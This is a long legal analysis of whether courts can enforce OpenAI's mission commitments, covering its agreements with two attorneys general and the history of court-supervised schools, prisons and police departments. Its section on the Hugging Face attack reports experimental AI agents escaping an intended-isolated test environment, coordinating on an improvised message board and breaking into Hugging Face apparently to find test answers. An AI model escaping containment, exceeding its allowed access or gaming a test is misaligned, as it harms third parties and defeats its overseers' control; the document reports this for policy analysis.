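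Hoffmann distinguished orders to achieve a result from orders to carry on an activity. A court that orders a company to put up a building can inspect the finished work and decide once whether it complies, but if it orders the company to run a business, it may have to rule on compliance repeatedly. The promise to keep the supermarket open also didn't specify how much Argyll had to sell or how much of the floor it had to use, so the parties could have argued about compliance until 2014.

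He added that a promise can be definite enough for a court to award damages for breaking it but too imprecise for the court to order someone to keep it. The same could be true of a developer's mission. But the landlord in this case only wanted money, and damages could give it roughly what it had lost, whereas no court could calculate what OpenAI would owe humanity. Hoffmann thought the objections to constant supervision could hold even where damages are inadequate, although he allowed for exceptions, such as a "gross breach of personal faith". His opinion doesn't bind American judges, who have supervised schools and prisons much more closely than he thought courts should supervise a shop.

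### How courts work with open standards

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's stated purpose is plain enough to enforce as written. Court practice gives this argument some support. Trustees and company directors must act in the interest of others, and judges regularly decide whether a trustee invested prudently or a director acted in good faith, though no statute lists the prudent investments. They rely on earlier cases, professional custom and expert witnesses.

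Usually, though, courts are judging something the fiduciary has already done, and the remedy is money or removal. Contempt requires a more specific violation. In a 1924 opinion about the railroad terminals of St. Louis, reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court considered a finding that the terminal company was not acting "in good faith as the impartial agents" of the railroads, and held that this alone was too vague to amount to contempt.

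Trust law also lets a court apply an open standard in advance. A trustee who is unsure about a plan can ask the court for instructions, and the judge approves or rejects the plan. The OpenAI Foundation's directors might do this before a major transaction. But they would have to choose to ask, and each ruling would cover only one plan.

In a consent decree, the parties can supply the definitions the mandate lacks. Engineers and lawyers from both sides can negotiate what counts as a "release" or a "safety evaluation", much as Microsoft's antitrust decree defined the communications protocols the company had to disclose. The Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a consent decree can give the plaintiffs more than a judge could have ordered after a trial. But the developer has to agree, and it knows better than any attorney general which definitions will soon be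 out of date. Vague language elsewhere in the decree won't fill the gaps, because under *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971) courts read a decree's scope from the text within its "four corners", not from what one party hoped to achieve.

A court can also order a process when it cannot order a result. Nobody can prove that a model is safe for humanity, but a court can easily establish whether a safety committee received the test results by March 1. The steps must be this definite. The order in LabMD also required a process, running a security program, but it failed because experts could disagree about whether a given program was good enough. Definite steps also answer much of Hoffmann's objection, because a report with a deadline is a small result that the court can inspect when it arrives. However, an organization can complete every step and still do what it had planned. For example, the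 safety committee might read alarming test results and still approve the release.

### What courts leave to directors

If someone challenged the committee's approval, a judge would probably defer to it. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith, honestly believing that it served the corporation. The judge doesn't ask whether she would have decided the same way. Courts apply similar rules to the directors of charities, and they interfere with a trustee's discretion only to prevent abuse. Courts defer because judges lack business experience and see every decision in hindsight, and because few people would serve on a board if an honest mistake could ruin them.

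The rule protects more decisions when the mission is broader. One director of the OpenAI Foundation could vote to release a model to spread its benefits, and another could vote against releasing it because of the dangers. Both would be pursuing the mission in good faith, and a court would let either decision stand.

Directors lose this protection if they have a personal stake in the decision, act in bad faith or fail to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held a company's directors liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting without having read the merger agreement. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A stockholder alleged that the board had no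 food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about problems, and the same court let the suit proceed. An AI developer's board would be open to a similar suit if it had no system for learning about dangerous test results.

Directors also can't rely on deference to break a clear term of the certificate or disobey a court order. If an order gives the safety committee thirty days with the test results, the board can't defend a nine-day review by saying it honestly thought nine days was enough. So a specific order takes decisions away from the directors, including some they might have made better than the judge.

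### Four promises written as orders

How much a judge gives up by being specific depends on the promise. The table below covers a hypothetical case in which OpenAI has broken four legally binding promises, and a judge can either repeat each promise or spell it out. The $25 billion figure comes from OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced that the company's foundation would initially focus on a commitment of that size to health and "AI resilience" (protecting society against AI's risks). The other numbers are hypothetical.

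| Promise | Vaguest order | Most specific order | Evidence of a breach of the specific order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit all of humanity | "OpenAI shall ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity." | "The OpenAI Foundation shall spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience by December 31, 2031, and publish audited accounts every year." | Accounts and grant records |
| Avoid concentrating power | "OpenAI shall not enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power." | "OpenAI shall not give any customer, investor or government exclusive use of a model for more than 90 days." | Contracts and records of who had access |
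| Open-source technology "when applicable" | "OpenAI shall seek to open source its technology for the public benefit when applicable." | "Within 12 months of first selling access to a model, OpenAI shall publish its weights and the code needed to run it, under a license that lets anyone use and change them." | The absence of the files, or a license with forbidden restrictions |
| Stop and assist a safer rival | "OpenAI shall stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first." | "If a panel of three court-appointed experts finds that a rival on the attached list is more likely than not to build AGI within two years, OpenAI shall, within 30 days, stop training new models and offer that rival a fifth of its computing power." | The panel's finding, training records and OpenAI's letters to the rival |

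It would be nearly impossible to prove that OpenAI had violated the vague order to benefit humanity, since AI will help some people and hurt others, and many other causes will affect both groups. OpenAI could also argue that it was unable to comply. A court can hold a defendant in civil contempt only if the defendant could have obeyed, and OpenAI cannot control how AGI affects everyone, especially if another company builds it. An accountant could check compliance with the specific order. But the Foundation could spend all $25 billion and still comply fully while OpenAI's own products did great harm. The specific order would turn a mission about AGI into a charitable budget, which is close to the role OpenAI proposed for its nonprofit in December 2024.

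In the promise about power, the difficult word is "unduly". A judge could see from contracts whether OpenAI had given someone exclusive use of a model, but power can also become concentrated through ordinary sales. A government could track its opponents with a model that anyone can buy. OpenAI could also keep its strongest model for itself. An order against exclusive deals would miss both cases, and it might block a sensible precaution, such as letting one security agency use a model for six months to repair weaknesses before hackers can exploit them. The judge could make an exception, but each exception would give OpenAI another way to classify a deal as permitted.

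Openness is the easiest of the four promises to enforce. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has published the weights and whether the files work. But the specific order removes the words "when applicable", which allow OpenAI to hold back a dangerous model. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so the judge could order a release that turns out to be a mistake and can't be undone. She could allow OpenAI to withhold a model if its safety committee certifies that publication would be dangerous. The committee would then decide when openness applies, and the court would mostly check whether it had signed the certificate.

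The judge would first have to establish that the last promise, to step aside for a rival, still exists. Sam Altman published new principles for OpenAI in April 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they don't mention stepping aside. The Charter contains the promise but leaves its specifics open, and courts seldom enforce a promise to agree on something later.

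The specific order solves this by giving the hardest judgment to a panel. The court could then verify that the experts had voted and that OpenAI had stopped training, but it could not know whether the experts' forecast was right. A list of rivals would also miss any company founded after the judge signed the order. Even if OpenAI obeyed, it might not help anyone, because the rival might refuse the computing power, or its lawyers might warn that an agreement between competitors to stop competing could violate antitrust law.

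## What do OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general let a court enforce?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. They agreed not to in exchange for specific commitments from OpenAI about its mission, safety, control and reporting. No other AI developer seems to have bound itself to a benefit mandate in this much detail.

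The California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed a memorandum with 28 numbered clauses. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made nearly the same commitments a condition of her Statement of No Objection to the restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the plan. The clause numbers below are California's. From clause 8 onward, the matching paragraph in Delaware's statement is generally numbered two lower.

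### The main clauses

Under Clause 8, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when dealing with safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Clauses 9 to 11 set out the powers of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. The Foundation and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does in these areas. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend the PBC board's meetings and receives the information its directors get. The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

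Three clauses cover independence and reporting. Within a year of the restructuring, one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board (14). At least once a year, the PBC must publish a report that demonstrates progress toward its mission (17). Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, senior PBC staff must be available every quarter, and OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" (18). No clause requires OpenAI to report a safety incident when one happens.

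Under clause 19, the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Foundation's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review these changes, so his office would have to pay for an expert to examine a dangerous model.

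The notice does not give the attorney general a veto. The Foundation controls the PBC through its special Class N shares, and clause 2 leaves the Foundation's board free to give them up. If the board decided to do so, the attorney general would have about three weeks to go to court. The memorandum sets out the rules for the notice more precisely than it defines a safety and security issue. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day, and one that lacks required information doesn't count at all.

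### A contract without a judge's signature

The memorandum is a contract, not a consent decree, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could not seek contempt for a breach alone. He would first have to prove the breach in San Francisco Superior Court, under clause 24, and persuade the judge to order OpenAI to perform the clause it had breached. OpenAI would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order. It could also argue that the breached clause was too vague for an injunction.

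The memorandum also has no monitor and sets no penalties. But it never expires, which is an advantage over most consent decrees. Under clause 27, it ends only if both sides agree in writing.

The parties to the California agreement are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The PBC, which builds the models, is not a party, although many of the clauses describe what it will do. A judge could order the Foundation to use its control over the PBC, but Bonta might need another legal basis for an order against the PBC itself.

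Outsiders can only ask Bonta to act. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, urged Bonta to revisit the deal. It argued that evidence from the trial then underway in Musk's lawsuit, which he later lost because he had sued too late, suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. This would matter legally because, under clause 22, Bonta's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. But even if the coalition is right, it would be hard to unwind a restructuring that investors have relied on since October 2025.

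### What a clerk, an expert or a judge could check

A court could enforce some clauses by checking dates and names, but enforcing others would require it to assess technical work or the directors' reasons.

| Clause | OpenAI's commitment | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | A clerk with lists of both boards |
| 19 | 21 days' notice of major changes | A clerk with a calendar |
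| 17 | A public report every year | A clerk could check that it exists, but a judge would have to decide whether it demonstrates progress |
| 18 | Regular meetings and timely information | A clerk could check the dates, and an expert could assess the information |
| 9 and 11 | The committee's approval right and its power to halt releases | A clerk could check that the committee has these powers, and an expert could assess whether it knows enough to use them |
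| 13 | The staff and technology that the Foundation "reasonably requires" | An expert in AI safety |
| 15 | A majority of independent directors on the PBC's board | A judge, who would have to decide whether a director's outside interests could sway her |
| 8 | Decisions on safety and security that consider only the mission | A judge, who would have to determine the directors' motives |

Clause 8 is the most ambitious of these and the hardest to enforce. Suppose the PBC's directors release a model before its safety tests are complete because a rival is about to release one. They may be worried about revenue, or they may believe, as the Charter says, that OpenAI has to stay at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out. The vote and the minutes would look the same either way. To tell which motive they had, a court would need private evidence like Brockman's notes from 2017, which came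 to light only because Musk sued.

Clause 8 requires the PBC's certificate of incorporation to contain the mission-only rule, and it does. OpenAI could therefore argue that it fulfilled the clause by filing the certificate, and that a director who later puts revenue first violates the certificate but not the memorandum. Clause 11 similarly guarantees the committee's authority to halt a release but doesn't oblige the committee to use it.

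Bonta would have a better argument under clause 5, which requires the Foundation's directors to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", or under ordinary charity law. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. That is probably right, but because courts usually defer to directors, Bonta would have to prove that the reasons were commercial.

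Clause 15 lets the PBC's board decide which of its own members are independent. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, also points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo owned shares. OpenAI signed that contract about two months after the memorandum. None of this clearly violates the clause, since the board may have concluded that the ties don't compromise anyone's judgment.

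### What remains secret

The public can't read the documents that determine how much power the committee has. Clause 9 quotes only part of one sentence from a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024. OpenAI has not published the rest of the consent, or the contract that is supposed to give the committee its approval right. Bonta is entitled to a copy of that contract and to advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The agreement on the staff and technology that the PBC provides to the Foundation is also private, as is what OpenAI tells the attorneys general at their meetings.

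Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether the committee may stop a risky internal experiment or only a release. OpenAI also hasn't explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders don't know, for example, whether the committee had to review OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared 20 of OpenAI's commitments with the public record. The group rated OpenAI compliant on five. It rated OpenAI "presumed compliant" on another eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a violation. It found possible violations of clauses 8, 13 and 15, and rated the remaining four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. A court could demand the documents missing from the public record, but only after somebody had sued.

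### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee had caused delays by asking for more information before its final review. He testified that nobody had pushed back. His testimony suggests the committee is more than a formality. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, when or why, so a court could not tell from the public record whether the delays made anyone safer.

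Two months later, OpenAI had its most serious known safety failure while testing how well its experimental models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. About 700 agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test.

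OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been posting to an improvised message board since May 12. An OpenAI team noticed this in May but didn't understand its significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7, and the attack soon followed. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning on these tests.

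Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI realized only then, about a week after the attack, that its own models were responsible. It announced this on July 21.

None of this involved releasing a model, so the committee's best-known power, which concerns releases, would not have helped. Its duty to oversee the safety of model development seems to cover the tests, and the choice to continue them after June 27 was the kind of decision clause 8 covers. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warnings before the attack. If nobody did, the committee had no decision to make, and a judge would have to ask why the warnings didn't reach it.

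### The critics and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that it casts doubt on whether OpenAI puts the mission first in safety decisions. The group also doubts the committee can do its job, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public evidence that any staff help them oversee the PBC. As of September the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The group thinks this description overlooks the nonprofit's duty to oversee the PBC.

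The staffing complaint shows how hard it would be to prove a breach of clause 13. The PBC has to provide what the Foundation reasonably requires, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. But nearly all of that board's members also sit on the PBC's board, which would pay for the staff. If the Foundation's board never asks for staff, the PBC can say it hasn't refused any request.

The group's other main criticism concerns the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI had promised to review the policy at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. The policy set no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, and OpenAI then rated its next model, Astra, critical for hacking. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower policy, written partly to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety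 law. The memorandum doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, so weakening the framework would not in itself breach the memorandum.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the group directly, but its public statements address some of the criticism. It has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. On August 18 it announced new safeguards, a slowdown in training and an update to the framework, and it later described better-isolated test environments and additional monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. These steps may do more for safety than anything in the memorandum, but they are voluntary, so if OpenAI ended the assessments, Bonta could not sue under the memorandum to restore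 them.

### The deadlines of October 2026

OpenAI met the deadline for the second director. On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who does not sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors serve on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the clause, but OpenAI complied with it, and anyone could verify that.

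Even this clause is ambiguous. It requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was a director when the parties signed, Christiano doesn't qualify. But the word more naturally means anyone on the board at the deadline, and Delaware's summary of the commitment gives only the number of directors required. A judge would almost certainly accept the appointment.

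OpenAI had not published its annual report by early September 2026, and it is unclear whether it did so by late October. It is also unclear when the report was due. Not For Private Gain expected it around the first anniversary of the restructuring, but "at least annually" could mean that the report covers the first full year and appears some months later, as a company's annual accounts do. Bonta could have avoided this ambiguity by putting a date in clause 17.

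The clause also doesn't specify what the report must contain. Not For Private Gain lists eight subjects the report should cover, including the committee's part in the decisions before the attack and OpenAI's plans to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. OpenAI could instead fill the report with stories about patients and teachers who use ChatGPT. A judge might find such a report inadequate but would have difficulty identifying a clause that required more.

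### What the attorneys general have done since the attack

Attorneys general who had no agreement with OpenAI acted first. On August 3, those of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could run the tests safely. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

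Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Baker (2026) reported on November 2, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Jennings's department in Delaware had followed with its own subpoena. Both attorneys general already met regularly with OpenAI under the agreements, but the agreements give them no right to search its files, so they had to use their ordinary powers to do that.

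On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, the court named in the memorandum for disputes. However, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds on its cover, California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate supervision.

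The complaint attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". When Bonta approved the restructuring a year earlier, he said the concessions he had secured would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). If the new allegation is true, OpenAI probably broke the mission-only rule as well. But Bonta has an easier case under the two laws, because he can sue the PBC directly and win by showing that OpenAI's public statements were misleading or its tests were hazardous, without proving what any director was thinking. He waived no claims by signing the memorandum, since clause 28 reserves all his rights.

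He also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to Xinhua, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta's lawyers complain that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

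Bonta seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the Foundation and the PBC would together owe $400,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, although Bonta could argue that every misled customer counts separately. He also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Most importantly, he wants a court order to end the unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. If Bonta wins such an order, or OpenAI agrees to one in a settlement, a judge could hold OpenAI in contempt for breaking it. The order would cover how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, which is a small part of benefiting humanity but much easier to define.

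## What have decades of court orders over schools, prisons and police achieved?

The order Bonta is seeking would let a judge in San Francisco supervise how OpenAI tests its models, perhaps for years. No court has supervised an AI developer in this way. But since 1955 American judges have supervised well over a thousand school districts, prisons, jails, mental hospitals and police departments, and researchers have tried to measure the results.

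### From schools to police departments

The practice began with segregated schools, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. In a second ruling a year later, it told federal trial judges to make school districts admit Black children "with all deliberate speed". Most southern districts took advantage of the vague timetable and did almost nothing. In 1964 only about 2% of Black students in the South attended mostly white schools, but by 1970 about a third did. By then, judges had started drawing attendance zones and ordering bus routes. Congress had also let the government withhold money from segregated districts, so court orders don't explain the whole increase.

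School desegregation orders helped Black students. In *Desegregation and Black Dropout Rates* (2004), the economist Jonathan Guryan compared districts whose plans took effect at different times. He estimated that the plans of the 1970s lowered Black students' dropout rate by two to three percentage points, about half of its decline that decade, and did not affect white students' rate. But Sean Reardon and colleagues found in *Brown Fades* (2012) that segregation gradually rose in districts after judges released them from their orders.

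Civil rights lawyers used the same method against prisons, often before the same judges. In 1970 a federal judge ordered Arkansas to reform its entire prison system. Court orders against police departments came later, after a 1994 law allowed the Justice Department to sue departments with a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights.

The rights in these cases were about as vague as OpenAI's mission. The Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments," for example, but doesn't specify how many doctors or toilets a prison must have. Judges made such rights specific by hearing evidence about one institution and then adopting numerical standards from the professions that run such institutions. In *Wyatt v. Stickney*, a suit over Alabama's mental hospitals, Judge Frank Johnson held in 1971 that patients confined for treatment have a right to receive it. He first let the state propose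 its own standards. When these fell short, the two sides and outside experts worked out a long list of standards, which he ordered the state to meet in 1972. The hospitals had to provide 80 square feet for each patient in a shared room, one toilet for every eight patients, and a minimum number of doctors and nurses. An inspector could check all of this quickly, but the case still lasted until 2003.

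### How common the orders were

Roughly every five years between 1983 and 2000, the Justice Department asked nearly every local jail and state prison whether it was under a court order about crowding or other conditions. Many legal scholars believed that judges had mostly given up on such orders by the late 1980s. Schlanger (2006), in *Civil Rights Injunctions Over Time*, used the answers to show that this was wrong:

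| Share of a state's inmates in institutions under court order | 1983–84 | 1988–90 | 1993–95 | 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State prisons, average state | 35% | 38% | 39% | 25% |
| State prisons, median state | 34% | 30% | 31% | 8% |
| Local jails, average state | 33% | 34% | 33% | 24% |
| Local jails, median state | 29% | 34% | 30% | 18% |

The drop came only after 1996, when Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which made the orders harder to win and easier to end. Schlanger considers other explanations, such as more conservative judges and less money for prisoners' lawyers, and finds them weaker because they fit the timing less well. She is probably right, but she had only one census from after the Act.

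The census counts court orders but can't show whether they worked. It also counts narrow and broad orders alike. In 2000 every prison in New York reported an order, but the orders there concerned religion and disability, while an order elsewhere might cover a prison's whole medical system.

To assess the effects on prisoners, Schlanger had to rely mainly on case studies, which tend to cover the largest and most bitter lawsuits. Some of the changes they describe are dramatic. In the 1970s, guards at Georgia State Prison routinely beat and shot inmates, and one study credits the litigation there with ending this. Scholars disagree about whether a similar case in Texas left prisoners better off.

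Many officials under court supervision welcomed the orders, because a sheriff can use one to get money from a reluctant county. "We 'cussed' the federal courts all the way to the bank," one jail administrator wrote. The orders therefore succeeded partly because some managers already wanted to comply.

The orders also became narrower and more expensive to win. In the 1970s, plaintiffs might challenge everything about a state's prisons in a single case. By the 1990s, they had to prove that each failing caused a particular harm. The trial over Pelican Bay, a California prison, involved 57 ordinary witnesses, ten experts and more than 6,000 exhibits. The prisoners' lawyers paid one of the experts, Steve Martin, to read every report of guards using force, which he had told them would be ideal but not doable.

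### What police decrees did to lawsuits, deaths and crime

The effects of police decrees are easier to measure, because crimes and lawsuits leave records whether or not a department is under a decree. The main studies' conclusions seem to conflict.

Two of the studies of police reform are favorable. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and the Reduction in Civil Rights Litigation*, followed 23 police departments and found that civil rights suits fell by roughly a quarter to a third under a decree. Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, found about 29% fewer killings by police where a court-appointed monitor oversaw the reforms, but no clear effect from federal intervention without a monitor.

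The other two are about crime. In *De-Policing* (2017), Rushin and Edwards found that some kinds of crime increased after the federal government intervened, mostly in the first years. In *Policing the Police* (2020), Devi and Fryer studied the investigations that usually come before a decree. Crime fell slightly after most of them. But in five cities, including Baltimore and Chicago, the investigation followed a death or beating that drew national outrage, and there Devi and Fryer estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. In Chicago, officers' recorded contacts with civilians fell by nearly 90% in the month after the investigation began.

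None of these studies compares departments that a judge chose at random. The Justice Department usually intervenes when a police department is at its worst, and some of these departments would have improved anyway. The number of lawsuits can also fall because people give up on suing, and police killings are rare enough that a few cases can change a city's figures. Devi and Fryer have a good answer to the objection that notorious incidents, rather than investigations, caused the rise in homicides. They found no similar rise in cities that had such an incident but no investigation. But their sample of five cities in turmoil is small, and their results provide little evidence about the decrees themselves, which came later or, in some cities, never.

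The findings may also all be true, because officers who avoid confrontations will probably kill fewer people and draw fewer lawsuits, but may also prevent fewer murders. A monitor who checked only compliance with the decree would report success even if murders rose.

### California's prison doctors

The longest-running court takeover of an institution's management concerns medical care in California's prisons. Prisoners filed the case, now called *Plata v. Newsom*, in April 2001. The state offered little resistance, and in June 2002 it agreed to an injunction requiring it to improve care prison by prison.

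Three years later, Judge Thelton Henderson found that the state had largely failed to carry out its own agreement. On average, one person was dying every week, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office. The prisons couldn't hire enough competent doctors at the salaries the state paid, and nobody in the bureaucracy had the authority to fix this. Fines would have come out of the same budget as the doctors' salaries. So in February 2006 Henderson gave a receiver the powers of the state's prison chief over medical care. He later waived state rules so that the receiver could pay doctors more.

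The receiver could not control crowding, however. The prisons held about twice as many people as they were designed for, and there was no room to treat them. In 2009 a panel of three federal judges found that crowding was the main cause of the poor care and ordered the state to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of capacity within two years. Prison Legal News' *Ninth Circuit Rebuffs California's Attempt to Terminate CDCR Medical Receivership* reported that this meant around 40,000 fewer prisoners. It also reported that California tried to end the receivership and lost, because the Ninth Circuit held that the 1996 Act had not taken away judges' power to appoint receivers.

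The Supreme Court upheld the population cap in *Brown v. Plata* (2011) by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, called it "perhaps the most radical injunction issued by a court in our Nation's history". California complied in 2015, after the state had sent many lower-level offenders to county jails and voters had reduced the penalties for some crimes.

The receivership has saved lives. In March 2015 Henderson wrote that preventable deaths had fallen dramatically and that his finding of one needless death a week no longer held. The receiver still saw serious gaps in medical records, scheduling and facilities. He began returning prisons to the state that year, starting with Folsom. The receiver's letter made that transfer "revocable" in case care got worse, according to Correctional News' *California Regains Oversight of Folsom State Prison*. He has since returned all but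 three prisons, according to *Plata v. Newsom*, a case history by the prisoners' lawyers at the Prison Law Office.

But the case is still open after 25 years. The receiver's organization, CCHCS (2026), was still reporting to the court in June. In August 2025, another federal judge also put the prisons' mental health care into receivership. *Ousted BOP Director Appointed Receiver for CDCR Mental Health Care* (Sharman, 2025) described this as "making good on a 30-year-old threat". At an April 2026 hearing that CalMatters (2026) transcribed, a state senator said medical and mental health services now cost the prison system more than $4 billion a year.

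### Rikers Island

New York City's jails have gone through much the same stages. In 2015 the city settled a suit over violence by guards on Rikers Island and accepted a monitor, Steve Martin. He reported for nearly a decade while the jails remained dangerous. In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions of her orders, and in May 2025 she decided to give control to an outside "remediation manager".

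In January 2026 Judge Swain chose Nicholas Deml, a former CIA officer who had run Vermont's prisons, to manage the Rikers Island jails. He reports to her court and replaced the mayor as the main decision-maker on major jail operations (Correctional News' *Federal Judge Names Nicholas Deml to Take Control of Rikers Island Operations* (2026)). He received financial, contracting and legal powers, among others (Queens Eagle's *Federal judge appoints former Vermont DOC boss to take over Rikers Island*). The city's correction commissioner stayed in office. Swain gave Deml at most seven years to fix the jails (Prison Legal News' *Judge Orders Rikers Manager Must Fix Jail in Seven Years Or Less* (2026)).

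Deml submitted his first plan in July. Kaye's *Remediation manager finds 'chaotic' conditions as Rikers reform effort begins* describes a brawl that shows the conditions he faced. One officer left both doors of a food pantry between two housing units unlocked, and another abandoned his post. Detainees rushed through the pantry, and more than two dozen people fought, some with broomsticks from an unlocked closet.

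The city had a reform-minded commissioner and a new mayor who wanted to close Rikers, and Martin at first noted "a positive shift". Kost (2026) reported in *NYC jail reform seemed on track* that by September Martin was accusing the jails department of "efforts to evade transparency". His team's *Status Report* (Nunez Independent Monitor, 2026), filed at the end of that month, found that the constitutional violations persisted and "in some cases, may have worsened".

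In October, Martin's team learned of a July 2023 memo that told officers in one unit to strip-search detainees whenever they left or returned to their cells. The memo went beyond the department's own policy, and the court's orders required the department to consult the monitor before issuing it. *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* (Kost, 2026) reports that the department said various leaders hadn't known about the memo either. The department agreed to withdraw it. Martin called the pace of reform "glacial". On December 3, Lau (2026) reported in *An 'ongoing risk of harm' on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor* that Martin had warned that detainees were still in danger.

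Deml has had less than a year, so it is too early to judge him. The ten years before him are a fairer test, and they suggest that a monitor can document a failure in great detail without being able to stop it.

Arizona may be the next state where a receiver runs prison health care. A federal judge ordered a receiver to take over care for the state's 25,000 prisoners on October 19, 2026, and Justice Elena Kagan refused to delay the takeover (Associated Press' *Supreme Court denies Arizona's bid to delay start of takeover of healthcare* (2026)). Two weeks later an appeals court gave the state a partial reprieve (Fischer's *Appeals court postpones takeover of Arizona prisons' health care* (2026)).

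### Who should run a city's schools?

Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod, law professors who had once brought such suits themselves, argue in *Democracy by Decree* (2003) that these orders take power from elected officials. Plaintiffs' lawyers and agency officials negotiate the terms, and both may want more spending on their program. A mayor who signs a decree can bind her successors for decades. One of the book's main examples is a 1979 order on special education in New York City's schools, which remained in force under successive mayors.

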